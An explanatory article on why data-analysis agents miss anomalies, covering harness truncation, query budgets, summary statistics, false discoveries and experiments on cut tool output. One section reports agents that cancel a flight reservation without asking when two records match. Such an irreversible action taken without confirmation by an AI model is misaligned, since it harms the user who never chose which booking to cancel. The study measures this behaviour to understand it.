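# Why autonomous data-analysis agents miss anomalies and leave hypotheses untested

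## How a data-analysis agent works, and three ways it can miss things

A data-analysis agent is a language model that repeatedly runs queries or code on data, reads the results and chooses the next step, until it writes an answer or a report. OpenAI's staff use one on a platform of 70,000 datasets (Xu, Suresh and Tang, *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, 2026), and Microsoft offers one as part of Fabric, its data platform.

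Many of these agents answer questions that a person types in. Others receive little more than a database and have to work out what is worth asking. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this ability investigatory intelligence and distinguish it from executional intelligence, the ability to carry out a task that someone else has defined. An agent that picks its own questions can write a report in which every number is right and still miss the most important thing in the data. This can happen in three ways, and telling them apart requires knowing what passes between the database and the model.

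### Tables, queries and row limits

A relational database stores data in tables. Each row is one record, and each column holds one attribute. A courier company might keep a table named `refunds`, with a row for every refund and columns for the date, the depot, the staff account that approved it, the amount, and how many hours late the parcel was. Real tables are often far too long to read through. *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used an extract of 1,630,187 rows and 31 columns from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest around the world.

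To get anything out of a table like that, a person or program writes a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. The query describes a smaller table, and the database builds it:

```
SELECT depot, SUM(amount) AS total
FROM refunds
GROUP BY depot
ORDER BY total DESC
LIMIT 10;
```

This query adds up the refunds for each depot, sorts the totals from largest to smallest and returns the first ten. `ORDER BY` does the sorting, and `LIMIT` sets the maximum number of rows returned. According to the manual for the PostgreSQL database system, SQL doesn't guarantee any particular row order without `ORDER BY`, and changing the limit can then change the order. Without `ORDER BY`, this query would still return ten depots, but they would be neither the ten largest nor a random ten.

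### One pass through the loop

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a program called a harness to open a database. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes how the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it, returns the results, and repeats until the work is done. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. At each step, the model either gives its final response or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again.

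A data-analysis agent's tool call is usually a SQL query. The harness passes it to the database, which returns a table. Because a language model takes in one long sequence of text, the harness has to write the table out as text before passing it to the model. It most often uses Markdown, a plain-text format that puts bars between columns, and sometimes JSON or HTML, according to the survey *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025).

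The harness then truncates the text to a size limit, which can be small compared with the data. *Known Limitations Across Recipes*, a documentation page from the data-catalogue company Alation, gives a limit of about 10,000 characters for the company's SQL tool. Microsoft caps its Fabric agent's responses at 25 rows and 25 columns. The model chooses its next step based on the remaining text and the earlier conversation.

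Keeping results short is useful because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, and a long run of queries can fill it. Models also recall details less reliably as the window fills, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls "context rot". But a cap on each result applies even when the window is nearly empty. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from Linux kernel traces and found that the agent's harness had cut a third of all tool results. The largest prompt filled less than 6% of the window, so a bigger window would not have prevented the cuts.

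Harnesses also differ in the notice they add when they cut a tool result. *TurnCost: Turns, Not Observations* (2026) covers coding agents, where truncation is rare, with 518 markers in 56,164 tool results. The harness included advice, such as narrowing the search, with 468 of those markers and left the other 50 bare. Another design keeps the whole result outside the prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can store query results and inspect them with commands that print the first or last lines of a file. This preserves the full result, but the model won't see the middle unless it also reads those lines.

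### Planner and executor

In a simple agent, one model does everything. Larger systems often divide the work between a planner, which decides what to ask of the data, and an executor, which turns each question into a query, runs it and returns an answer. DataSTORM, built by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, works this way. The planner and executor exchange questions and answers in ordinary English. To answer a question, the executor looks up the tables, then tries out and corrects SQL, taking at most 15 steps.

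The split exists because translating a question into a correct query can be fiddly. ACLED spreads an event's participants over four columns, so a query that searches two of them returns a different count of protesters from one that searches all four. If the planner had to follow every such attempt, its prompt would soon fill with failed SQL. Anthropic gives the same reason for using sub-agents in general. A sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

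The drawback is that the planner usually sees a short answer instead of the full table. The harness cuts the database's table down, and the executor then summarises what is left. Sometimes the executor passes on nothing. Sehgal and colleagues counted 98 cases of this among 554 workers, as the executors in their fault-finding agent are called. Whichever component wrote the verdict could not tell a missing report from a report that nothing was found.

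### Three kinds of omission

*Evidence retrieved but cut.* The agent ran a correct query whose result contained the anomaly, but the harness dropped those rows or columns before the model read them. This is hard to notice afterwards because, as Sehgal and colleagues point out, a run's log normally records the text that reached the model, not the full result. A `LIMIT` in the model's own query can hide the same rows, but the model wrote that limit and can in principle take it into account.

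An agent can miss an anomaly because no query touched the part of the data that contains it, or because no query computed the breakdown that would reveal it. Every agent has this problem to some degree, since even a modest table allows more combinations of columns, filters and time periods than any run can try. Liu, Jiang and colleagues say their own planner cannot investigate every query of interest, and they name truncated tables as its other practical limitation. Their remedy is to attach summary statistics to every result.

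*Querying only to follow up existing ideas.* This problem concerns where the questions come from, and it predates language models. In the 1970s the statistician John Tukey argued for what he named exploratory data analysis, especially in his 1977 book of that title. The textbook chapter *Exploring data* recounts that he contrasted it with confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand, and compared it to detective work. An exploratory analyst looks at the data from many sides, with what Tukey called a "real emphasis on the discovery of the unexpected" (quoted in O'Reilly's *Exploratory Data Analysis*).

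Liu, Jiang and colleagues take a further distinction from a 2016 text by Andy Kirk, a data visualisation specialist. A 2021 version, *Exploratory data analysis*, separates two ways of reasoning during exploration. In deductive reasoning, the analyst starts with a specific curiosity or hypothesis and looks for evidence about it in the data. In inductive reasoning, the analyst plays around with the data and waits to see what emerges. (Kirk compares only deductive reasoning to detective work, while Tukey compared exploration as a whole to it.) For agents, deductive querying means querying the data to check an existing idea, and inductive exploration means looking through the data without a set idea.

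Kirk sees value in deduction, because nobody can follow every lead even in a small dataset, and a good hunch saves time. But Kirk also thinks induction is more likely to uncover "unknown unknowns", the things an analyst does not know to look for. An agent that only deduces cannot find them that way. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also concede that their planner inherits its underlying model's biases when it forms hypotheses.

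Purely deductive querying leads to the unasked question, so the two problems overlap, but they need different fixes. A larger allowance of questions would help an agent that simply ran out. When an agent's questions all come from the same few ideas, though, a larger allowance mostly adds detail about those ideas. Finding something unexpected then requires a check that doesn't depend on them, such as a routine look at every column.

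### How the failures compound

Suppose that refunds at the courier company rose in spring, and a manager asks an agent to find out why. The planner starts from the sensible idea that late parcels cause refunds, and has the executor compare refunds with delays for each depot and week. The database returns several hundred rows in alphabetical order of depot. Refunds at York tripled in weeks when the parcels were on time, but the York rows are near the bottom of the table, and the harness drops them because it keeps only the top.

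The executor reports that refunds rise with delays in the rows it has. That fits the planner's idea, so the planner asks its remaining questions about delays by weekday, route and parcel size. It never requests a breakdown of refunds by staff account, where one account at York would have stood out at once. The report attributes the refunds to late deliveries and recommends more drivers.

Keeping the York rows might have saved this analysis by giving the planner evidence against its idea. Even without them, a check of the most frequent values in each column could have revealed the staff account, as could a few more questions about something other than delays. Instead, the cut removed the York rows, and because the planner was committed to its idea, it never went back for them. Microsoft documents a milder version of this problem in its own product, where a user who requests all rows for the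 year gets at most 25, and the agent may then answer follow-up questions from those 25. Microsoft advises starting a new chat in such cases.

A wrong query would have made the totals themselves false, for example by joining two tables so that some refunds counted twice. Xu and colleagues list faulty joins and unhandled missing values among the errors that can silently corrupt a result. When an intermediate result looks wrong, such as an empty table, their agent looks for the cause and tries again. They test the agent by comparing its output with that of hand-written SQL for the same question. This comparison can catch a wrong answer, but it can't show that a question is missing from the list.

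An invented number is a different kind of error. It appears in the report but in no query result, so a reader can catch it by opening the cited table. In the York session, that check would find no errors. Real reports can also get most of their numbers right while leaving relevant parts of the data unexplored. Liu, Jiang and colleagues checked 50 numerical claims from DataSTORM's reports by hand and judged that 43 matched the cited table and that none rested on a substantively wrong query. On another benchmark, they examined 20 reference findings that the system had matched poorly. They attributed nine to errors in the reference list and the other eleven to the system's failure to explore the relevant direction. These are small samples from two different sets of tasks, so they don't give an overall rate of omission.

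### Terms for the evidence

Much of the evidence on these failures comes from benchmarks, which give different systems the same tasks and score them by the same rule. Benchmarks for open-ended exploration usually score an agent's report against a list of findings that a good report should contain. The benchmark in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, for example, lists 2,058 such findings, drawn from clinical notes, survey responses and the text of company reports. The agents explored the structured data that accompanied those sources.

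Since a report can express the same finding in many ways, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to make the comparison. Judges can fail too. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tried Llama-3, an open model from Meta, as a judge, but it gave nearly every finding 7 out of 10, a score it had copied from an example in its instructions. They replaced it with other models.

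An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system and measures what changes. For example, researchers can run an agent with and without its summary statistics, on the same topics and with the same judge. The difference in results estimates how much the statistics add to that agent, and they might add more or less to another.

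## What arithmetic shows about cut tables, question budgets and summary statistics

Some of what an agent will miss is predictable by counting alone, without an experiment. The example tables below are invented, and figures without a cited source are calculated from the stated assumptions.

### How often a cut hides every odd row

Suppose a query returns N rows, the harness shows the model k of them, and a of the N rows are anomalous. If the anomalous rows sit at random positions, each has a chance of 1 − k/N of falling outside the visible part. The chance that the model sees none of them is therefore about

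(1 − k/N)^a

This treats the rows as independent, which is not quite right, because each row that falls outside leaves one fewer place there for the next. The exact answer multiplies (N − k)/N by (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) and so on, until there are *a* factors. In a large table the difference is negligible.

If a query returns 10,000 rows of 100 characters each, a 10,000-character cap like the one on Alation's SQL tool leaves about 100 rows. If 20 of the 10,000 rows are anomalies, the chance that all 20 stay hidden is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Under the 25-row cap in Microsoft's Fabric agent, it is 95%. The harness would need to show about 1,400 rows to have a 95% chance of including at least one anomaly.

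Even when a cut table still includes anomalous rows, it includes only one about nine times in ten. One odd refund among 100 looks like a typing error, whereas 20 from the same staff account would look like fraud.

All this assumes random positions, and real results rarely come in random order. Without `ORDER BY`, rows come back "in whatever order the system finds fastest to produce", according to PostgreSQL's *SELECT* documentation. That is often close to the order in which they entered the table, so anomalies from one bad week will lie next to each other. If the 20 rows form a single block at a random place, the block touches the first 100 rows only about 1% of the time. A deliberate sort can make things much better or much worse:

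| Order of the 10,000 rows | Chance that the first 100 include none of the 20 odd rows |
|---|---|
| Random | 82% |
| Odd rows together in one block, at a random place | 99% |
| By amount, largest first, where the odd amounts are the largest | 0% |
| By amount, smallest first, with the same odd amounts | 100% |
| Alphabetically by depot, where all the odd rows are at York and York comes last | 100% |

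The right sort solves the problem completely, but the model has to pick both the column and the direction. Sorting refunds from largest to smallest, for example, hides a depot whose refunds suddenly dropped to zero. A harness that keeps the first and last 50 rows would show both the highest and lowest values, but only for the sorted column.

Repeating a sorted query doesn't help either, because it returns the same 100 rows. Five separate random samples of 100 rows would lower the chance of missing all 20 anomalies from 82% to 37%. PostgreSQL can draw random samples with its `TABLESAMPLE` clause. The `BERNOULLI` method selects or skips each row independently. The faster `SYSTEM` method selects whole blocks of stored rows, so anomalies stored together tend to appear together or not at all.

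### 465 pairs of columns and 22 questions

Even when a table isn't cut, an agent sees only the results of the queries it runs. A table with c columns has c(c − 1)/2 pairs of columns, so the 31-column ACLED extract has 465. Liu and colleagues report that DataSTORM's budget on another benchmark was two questions in the first round and five in each of four more rounds, for a total of 22. If each question examined one pair, that budget would cover just under 5% of the pairs in a 31-column table. Some patterns appear only across three columns, and a table that wide has 4,495 sets of three.

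The visibility formula applies to questions as well as rows. If five of the 465 pairs hold something worth reporting and an agent picks 22 pairs at random, it misses all five about 78% of the time.

This count overstates the agent's shortfall in some respects. One question can involve several columns, and a question about five columns covers ten pairs. In principle, 22 questions of that size could cover 220 pairs, nearly half the total, but only if no pair came up twice, and questions about conflict will repeatedly involve dates and places. Many pairs also don't need a question. For example, ACLED has one column for the type of event and another for the type of disorder, which are obviously related. A planner with knowledge of the subject can skip hundreds of pairs like that.

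But a planner orders its questions by guesses about where the pattern lies, much as `ORDER BY` sorts rows. Asking 22 questions is plenty when the pattern lies where the planner looks first, while the chance of finding a pattern near the bottom of its list is close to zero, not 5%.

Looking at columns one at a time is much cheaper, since a table of 31 columns needs only 31 lines of statistics.

### One odd month in sixty

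Suppose a table lists monthly event counts over five years, and the count is 50 in every month except one, when it is 900. The harness shows the model ten of the 60 rows. If the odd month is equally likely to be anywhere in the table, the chance that it is among those ten is 10/60, or one in six. Otherwise, all ten rows contain 50, and the model could reasonably conclude that nothing much happened in those five years.

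Now let the harness add summary statistics for the whole column:

- minimum: 50
- median: 50
- mean: 64.2
- maximum: 900

The mean is (59 × 50 + 900) / 60 = 3,850 / 60. The maximum alone reveals the anomaly, and the mean shows how isolated it is. Subtracting 900 from the total of 3,850 leaves an average of 50 for the other 59 months. The minimum is also 50, so each of those months must be exactly 50. Four numbers and a row count therefore determine all 60 values, though not their order.

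The summary statistics still don't show which month reached 900, or whether that figure is a real surge or the result of someone loading the same file many times. A follow-up query that sorts by count identifies the month, and the planner now has a reason to run it. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a maximum far above the mean and median could prompt a question about which months had the most incidents.

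Anomalies are harder to spot in summary statistics of real data than in this example. Real counts vary, and if ordinary months range from 20 to 90, a quiet-season month with 80 events won't stand out in any of the four figures. The mean also becomes less useful in longer tables. One value of 900 among 9,999 values of 50 raises it only to 50.1, although the maximum still stands out. In columns such as refund amounts or battle deaths, a few values are normally far larger than the rest, so a high maximum gives the planner little reason to look closer.

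### When the statistics look normal

Suppose the courier company has paid 100 refunds of £5 for letters and 100 refunds of £400 for sofas. Then someone swaps two amounts, so that one letter gets £400 and one sofa gets £5. The amount column keeps the same minimum, maximum, mean, median, number of distinct values and list of most frequent values, because it still holds the same 200 numbers and none of these statistics depends on which row a number is in. Even shuffling the whole column at random, which would destroy every link between item and amount, would leave these statistics unchanged.

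The £400 letter is a conditional anomaly because the amount is ordinary in its column but unusual for a letter. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) plants such anomalies by changing 5% of outcomes so that they conflict with similar records but stay within the observed range.

Breaking the amounts down by item exposes the swap, because the largest letter refund jumps from £5 to £400. But someone has to choose that breakdown, which brings back the problem of the 465 pairs. Even the right pair can mislead. In *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017) built a dataset in which two variables rise together overall, with a correlation of +0.81 on a scale from −1 to +1, but within each subgroup one falls as the other rises. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and detecting it takes a third column that identifies the subgroups.

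The best-known demonstration that similar statistics can hide different data is Anscombe's quartet, which the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. It consists of four sets of eleven points, each point with an x and a y value. In all four sets x averages 9, y averages 7.50, and the variances match almost exactly. The correlation is about 0.816 every time, and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x. On a graph the four look nothing alike:

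| Set | Shape on a graph | Mean of y | Median of y | Maximum of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Loose upward trend | 7.50 | 7.58 | 10.84 |
| II | Smooth curve | 7.50 | 8.14 | 9.26 |
| III | Straight line with one stray point | 7.50 | 7.11 | 12.74 |
| IV | Ten points in a vertical line, one far off | 7.50 | 7.04 | 12.50 |

The medians and maxima differ between the sets, so the quartet is less likely to mislead an agent that receives those figures than one that receives only means and correlations. In sets III and IV, a maximum above 12 with a median near 7 would hint at the outlier. But the column statistics would not reveal the curve in set II, because a curve is a relationship between x and y, and the x columns of sets I, II and III are identical.

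Adding medians doesn't solve the problem in general. Matejka and Fitzmaurice start from one dataset and nudge its points at random, steering them towards a target shape. They keep a nudge only if the chosen statistics stay the same to two decimal places. After 200,000 steps, which take about ten minutes on a laptop, the data has the new shape and the same statistics. For one collection of datasets, they held the medians, the interquartile ranges (the spread of the middle half of the values) and the rank correlation constant. For another, they produced six differently shaped distributions of a single variable with identical boxplots, which means the same median and quartiles. Because they constructed these matches deliberately, their datasets prove that such cases are possible but don't show that they are common.

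Statistics can also be correct for the wrong set of rows. Consider this query on the table of monthly counts:

```
SELECT month, events
FROM monthly_counts
ORDER BY month
LIMIT 10;
```

If the harness computes its statistics from the ten returned rows, the minimum, median, mean and maximum are all 50 unless those rows include the odd month. The planner therefore receives statistics that support the wrong conclusion five times in six. Sorting by `events` in descending order would include the 900, but the mean of those ten rows would be 135, more than twice the true mean.

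Querying the database for `AVG(events)` and `MAX(events)` avoids this. PostgreSQL computes aggregates before it sorts the rows, and it applies `LIMIT` last, so these figures cover all 60 months. Cutting the table in the harness doesn't affect the statistics either, as long as the harness computes them before it makes the cut.

Liu and colleagues compute statistics for each column "in the returned table", so the statistics cover only the data that the query returns. A filter narrows that coverage just as `LIMIT` does, and a column that the query leaves out gets no statistics. If the courier company's agent requests only depots, weeks and delays, no summary will include the staff account at York.

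### The cost of testing everything

As the £400 letter suggests, an obvious fix is to have a program test every pair of columns and show the model whatever stands out. A computer can easily run all 465 tests, but many of the results that stand out will be flukes.

A statistical test at the 5% level flags two unrelated columns as related 5% of the time. With 465 unrelated pairs, that gives about 23 false alarms on average (465 × 0.05). This is the multiple comparisons problem. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) illustrates it with 60 tests, which give three false discoveries on average. The pairs in a table overlap, since each column belongs to 30 of them, but this only affects how much the number of false alarms varies from one table to the next, not the average.

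Suppose five of the 465 pairs really are related and the tests flag all five. The planner then receives about 28 flagged pairs, 23 of them false, and its 22 questions aren't enough to check each one.

Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues, in *Towards Sustainable Insights*, warned of this danger in tools that automatically suggest charts and correlations. Their own survey produced a spurious correlation between going to saunas and knowing that the database researcher Mike Stonebraker is not a character in *The Simpsons*. People mistake such patterns for real ones even without a formal test. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, point out that a pattern in a chart can look like an insight when it comes from noise. Sarma et al. (2024) describe a study in which participants were asked to report "any reliable observations"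 in a synthetic dataset, and more than 60% of the insights they reported were false.

An agent can report the month with 900 events without running a test, because that number is in the table. But a claim that two columns are related needs a test if it is meant to hold beyond the rows the agent looked at.

One way to limit false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 465 tests, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, and the chance of even one false alarm stays at or below 5%. But the correction also misses many real relationships. If a true relationship is three standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of chance variation in the estimate, the ordinary test detects it about 85% of the time and the corrected test about 19%.

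The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It ranks the pairs by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no relationship. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/465, the second smallest with twice that, the tenth with ten times that, and so on. It then accepts every pair up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. This allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the accepted findings.

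That ranking requires all the p-values at once. But an agent chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, and often nobody has counted how many comparisons it made. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, note that the existing methods don't apply directly to this kind of work and propose other procedures.

Testing findings on a fresh sample avoids the need to count every comparison made during the search. The analyst splits the rows at random, searches one half freely, and tests only the resulting findings on the other half. Of 23 false alarms, about one would pass the second test. Each half contains less data, however, so weak relationships are harder to find. If the database keeps growing and the analyst can wait, next month's records can serve as the fresh sample.

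Language models that revise their own analyses also need protection against false positives. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built experiments from real databases and assigned a treatment that had no effect. Eleven models had ten rounds to analyse each experiment, seeing the estimated effect after every attempt, and then chose which analysis to report. They reported a significant effect in 11.1% of the experiments, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Their first analyses, made before they saw any results, had a false-positive rate of 7.5%, so the search added about 3.6 percentage points. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have produced at least one false positive in about 40% of experiments, but ten analyses of the same outcomes tend to agree.

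The method that He and colleagues propose provides the benefit of a fresh sample without reserving half the data. The outcomes arrive in batches, and the agent must commit to its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's outcomes. It can then use those outcomes to improve its analysis of later batches, but not to redo the current one. With this rule, the false-positive rate was 6.8%, and every record still contributed to the final estimate.

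## Experiments on cut and stored tool output

The visibility formula gives the chance that a cut hides every odd row, but not how the agent will react. The agent might run a narrower query, guess what is missing, or treat the shortened result as complete. To find out, researchers have given agents the same tool results in different forms. In the three main studies, agents diagnosed faults from Linux kernel traces, ran a chemistry simulator, and fixed software bugs; none of these studies involved SQL tables. Two other experiments are closer to database work because they change what a record search returns.

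### How a fixed-length cut deletes whole fields

In the fault-finding agent that Sehgal and colleagues studied, each tool result was a JSON object, a set of named fields that always came in the same order. The harness kept the first 6,000 characters and dropped the rest. A similar result at the courier company might look like this:

```
{"depots": [ ...200 rows... ], "staff_accounts": [ ...60 rows... ]}
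```

If the depot rows fill 6,000 characters, the model receives no staff accounts, even if some of them are anomalous. With fewer depot rows, the same cut might remove nothing. The shortened text also stops mid-record without its closing brackets, so it is not valid JSON.

Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, and each cut broke the JSON, although the largest prompt used only 5.75% of the context window. Among the cut results, one list of containers (isolated environments in which programs run) reached the model in only 4.7% of calls, while a neighbouring list reached it in 99.3%.

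The agent's accuracy followed the same split. It found 40 to 55 of 60 faults that started a new process, depending on the test application, and these showed up in the early list. When the fault was in a container that was already running, it showed up only in the late list, and the agent found between 0 and 24 of 60. The cut is a likely cause, but faults of the second kind may simply be harder to see in a kernel trace, as the researchers had first assumed. Comparing scores before and after the repair wouldn't show whether the cut was responsible, because the researchers added two new analysis tools at the same time.

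They did establish what the cut does to the data by passing 864 recorded results through both the original cut and a repaired one that removes whole rows. The original cut broke every result over the limit, while the repaired one broke none. The original broke half of the process listings, compared with 1% of the small summaries. A database agent should see a similar difference between a query that lists rows and a `GROUP BY` that returns a few totals.

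A fixed-length cut removes different parts of a SQL result depending on the layout. A Markdown table is written row by row, so the cut removes the bottom rows. If the harness writes the result as JSON with one list per column, the cut removes the last columns for every row, and the text could keep a month's count of 900 events but lose its date.

Sehgal and colleagues read the code of seven agent frameworks to see how common such cuts are. LangChain's core library kept the first 500 characters of tool output, and smolagents deleted the middle of any result over 20,000 characters, both without regard to the text's structure. Three frameworks didn't cut tool output at all, which leaves the context window as the only limit, and one cut only its own tracing data. The seventh had a component for shell commands that cut output by whole lines and reported the cut.

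### When a cut changes the answer

To isolate the effect of the cut, the same researchers ran a controlled experiment on smaller traces, with the limit scaled down to match. The model, tools and task stayed the same, but the harness delivered the output in four ways. One version cut by whole rows, one used the original fixed-length cut, and one used that cut with the fields in reverse order. A control reversed the fields without cutting. The table gives the results for faults that started a new process. Its figures for tool calls, computations and yield (findings recorded per computation run) are medians.

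| Delivery | Correct answers | Tool calls | Computations | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Fixed-length cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Fixed-length cut, fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Fields reversed, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 16 | 0.61 |

Cutting tool output damaged about 27 results in a typical run without lowering accuracy. The agent still recorded about 11 findings, as it did with uncut output, but it needed up to twice as many computations to get them.

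This refuted the researchers' prediction, written down beforehand, that accuracy would drop when they reversed the fields. They expected a drop because the reversal would move the list that named the faulty process from the front of the result, which the cut kept, to the back, which it deleted. The list did disappear, but the agent still named the process in all 15 runs. That process was the busiest in the trace, with 14% of all kernel events, so it appeared in the first rows of every sorted table the agent made.

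Sehgal and colleagues concluded that cutting tool output produces wrong answers only when the agent has no other way to get the evidence, and that extra work is the first sign of trouble. They arrived at this rule after their prediction failed, so the experiment suggested the rule without testing it. A proper test needs a fault that the agent can find when it receives the full output but can't find any other way. Their first three attempts failed because the agent couldn't find the fault even with the full output.

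A later attempt used a trace from a real deployment with 21 containers. The faulty one was among five similar Java containers, each with about 1.4% of kernel events, so sorting by activity would not expose it. The full listing was 33,370 characters long. The original cut kept 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late list, where all the evidence of this kind was. The agent identified the fault in three of six runs with the repaired harness and in none of five with the original cut. This fits the rule, but if the cut made no difference, all three correct answers would still fall in the repaired group about 12% of the time.

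An agent can often use SQL to find an anomaly that was cut from the tool output. If the harness drops the York rows from a long listing, a query that totals refunds by depot and sorts the results can still put York near the top if its refunds are large. But a staff account responsible for 1.4% of refunds would be as hard to find as the Java container.

Results may also be worse in open-ended exploration. Every run in the experiment began with a one-line report of a symptom, so the agent knew there was a fault and could keep looking until it found it. An agent given only a database does not know whether there is anything to find. If the cut removes the one odd month, the agent has no reason to do the extra work that made up for the cut in this experiment.

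### When the full result is in a file

Claude Code can store a long result in a file so that nothing is deleted, but this helps only if the agent opens the file. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Each of the 158 multiple-choice questions required the agent to set up a simulation and find one number in its output. In one condition, the agent received the simulator's report directly, cut to 100,000 characters if it was longer. In another, it received a table of contents and had to open the sections it wanted.

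With the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42–60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Instead, the GPT models mostly had PHREEQC write selected quantities to a second file and read that file.

The second file held the same values with more digits, and this caused errors. In one question the correct pH was 2.751, as printed in the report. GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in its own file, dropped the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750. When rounding and truncating led to different options, GPT-5.2 chose the truncated value in 26 of 35 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1 of 35.

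The simulator is deterministic, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations the agents had requested. When the report was in a file, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had computed the right value about as often as when it was not, but they gave it as their answer less often.

To rule out differences between simulations, Zhang and colleagues then stopped GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions just after the first successful simulation and continued each one twice, once with the report in view and once with the table of contents. Over three repeats, accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% without it, a loss of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). Since both continuations used the same simulation, the loss must come from how its output was delivered.

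An instruction that named the report as the authoritative source and told the agent not to answer from its own files fixed the problem. Agents then skipped the report in fewer than 2% of runs, and when they saw the correct value they answered correctly about 99% of the time. GPT-5.2 returned to roughly its original accuracy. GPT-5.1 gained about eight points but stayed about five below its score with the report in view. An instruction to round correctly, which didn't mention any file, had no consistent benefit. Showing the report whenever it fitted within 100,000 characters worked about as well as naming it as the authoritative source.

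Final accuracy can hide this behaviour. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in about four in ten runs but scored no worse than with the report in view, because its simulations produced the right value more often in the file condition. Its accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.6% with the instruction. The GPT models ran without a reasoning-effort setting, so newer models that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

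A data-analysis agent similarly has to choose which file to read when its harness stores a full query result and the agent also writes its own summary. In the chemistry test, both files usually held the answer, so choosing the wrong one mostly meant losing a digit of precision. But an agent's summary of a refunds table might leave out the staff-account column altogether, and the agent could not recover that data from the summary.

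### What agents do when they know a result is incomplete

A cut result does less harm if the agent notices that output is missing and retrieves it. *TurnCost* also reports that coding agents' next action after a cut was a narrower query in 76.9% of cases when the truncation marker came with advice, and in 44.0% when it did not. No agent repeated the identical command, and only one of the 468 cuts with advice ended the run.

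The advice probably helps, but nobody assigned it at random. There were only 50 bare markers, and they may have come from different tools or followed different kinds of command. The logs also don't show whether the narrower query recovered what the cut had removed. Narrowing a database query can make matters worse. If an agent responds to a cut table by filtering to London, it will get a complete result with no York rows. A query that totals refunds by depot would cover every row.

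Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did vary the notice in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. In their experiment, a user asks the agent to do something irreversible to one record, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Two reservations match, so the safe course is to ask which one the user means. The researchers changed what the search returned and measured how often the agent went ahead without asking.

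| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| First of two records, no notice | 79% | 93–100% |
| First record, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| First record, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Knowing that a second record existed deterred the earlier agents from cancelling much less than seeing it did. Most of them could report the number of records when asked, but most of those that could still cancelled in at least a quarter of their runs. One more search call would have shown the second record, and runs in which the agent made that call rarely ended in a cancellation.

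The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, opened the second record every time they saw the count. Greater reasoning effort may partly explain this. When Zhao and colleagues raised it from low to high in the open model gpt-oss-120b, the share of runs that opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%. But even the newest models went ahead when the search returned one record without a warning.

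Fetching one more reservation is also far easier than reading thousands of missing rows, and other studies found agents much less likely to go back for more. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined the logs of a program that sits between coding agents and services such as issue trackers. Agents could request the next part of any result that was too long, but none ever did. Those logs come from a single deployment, and data from two other teams did not confirm the finding.

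Petrova and colleagues also tested whether putting the most relevant item first helps. They gave five models a list of candidate files and asked which one contained the code behind a reported bug. Ranking the files by keyword put the right one at the top in 70–72% of tasks instead of 50%, but no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.8 points. The models usually found the right file as long as it was anywhere in the visible part. If tables work the same way, which rows are kept matters more than their order. Order may matter more in data analysis than in this test, though, because an odd refund is harder to recognise than a file that matches a bug report.

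Storing removed text for later retrieval had no clear benefit in coding either. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a harness that deleted old tool results with one that also let the model recall them. Recall raised the success rate in 15 of 32 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and made no difference in three. In more than half of the settings where the recall tool was available, the model never used it. These models could read the results before the harness removed them, so they had less reason to go back than an agent that never saw the rows cut from its output.

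### Incomplete results from databases

Caps are also common in research on agents that write SQL. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) showed its agents at most 50 rows per result. *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026) showed its agents at most 8,000 characters on one set of tasks and 4,000 on another. Researchers usually set such a cap without testing its effect, so the scores don't measure how much the cap lowers performance.

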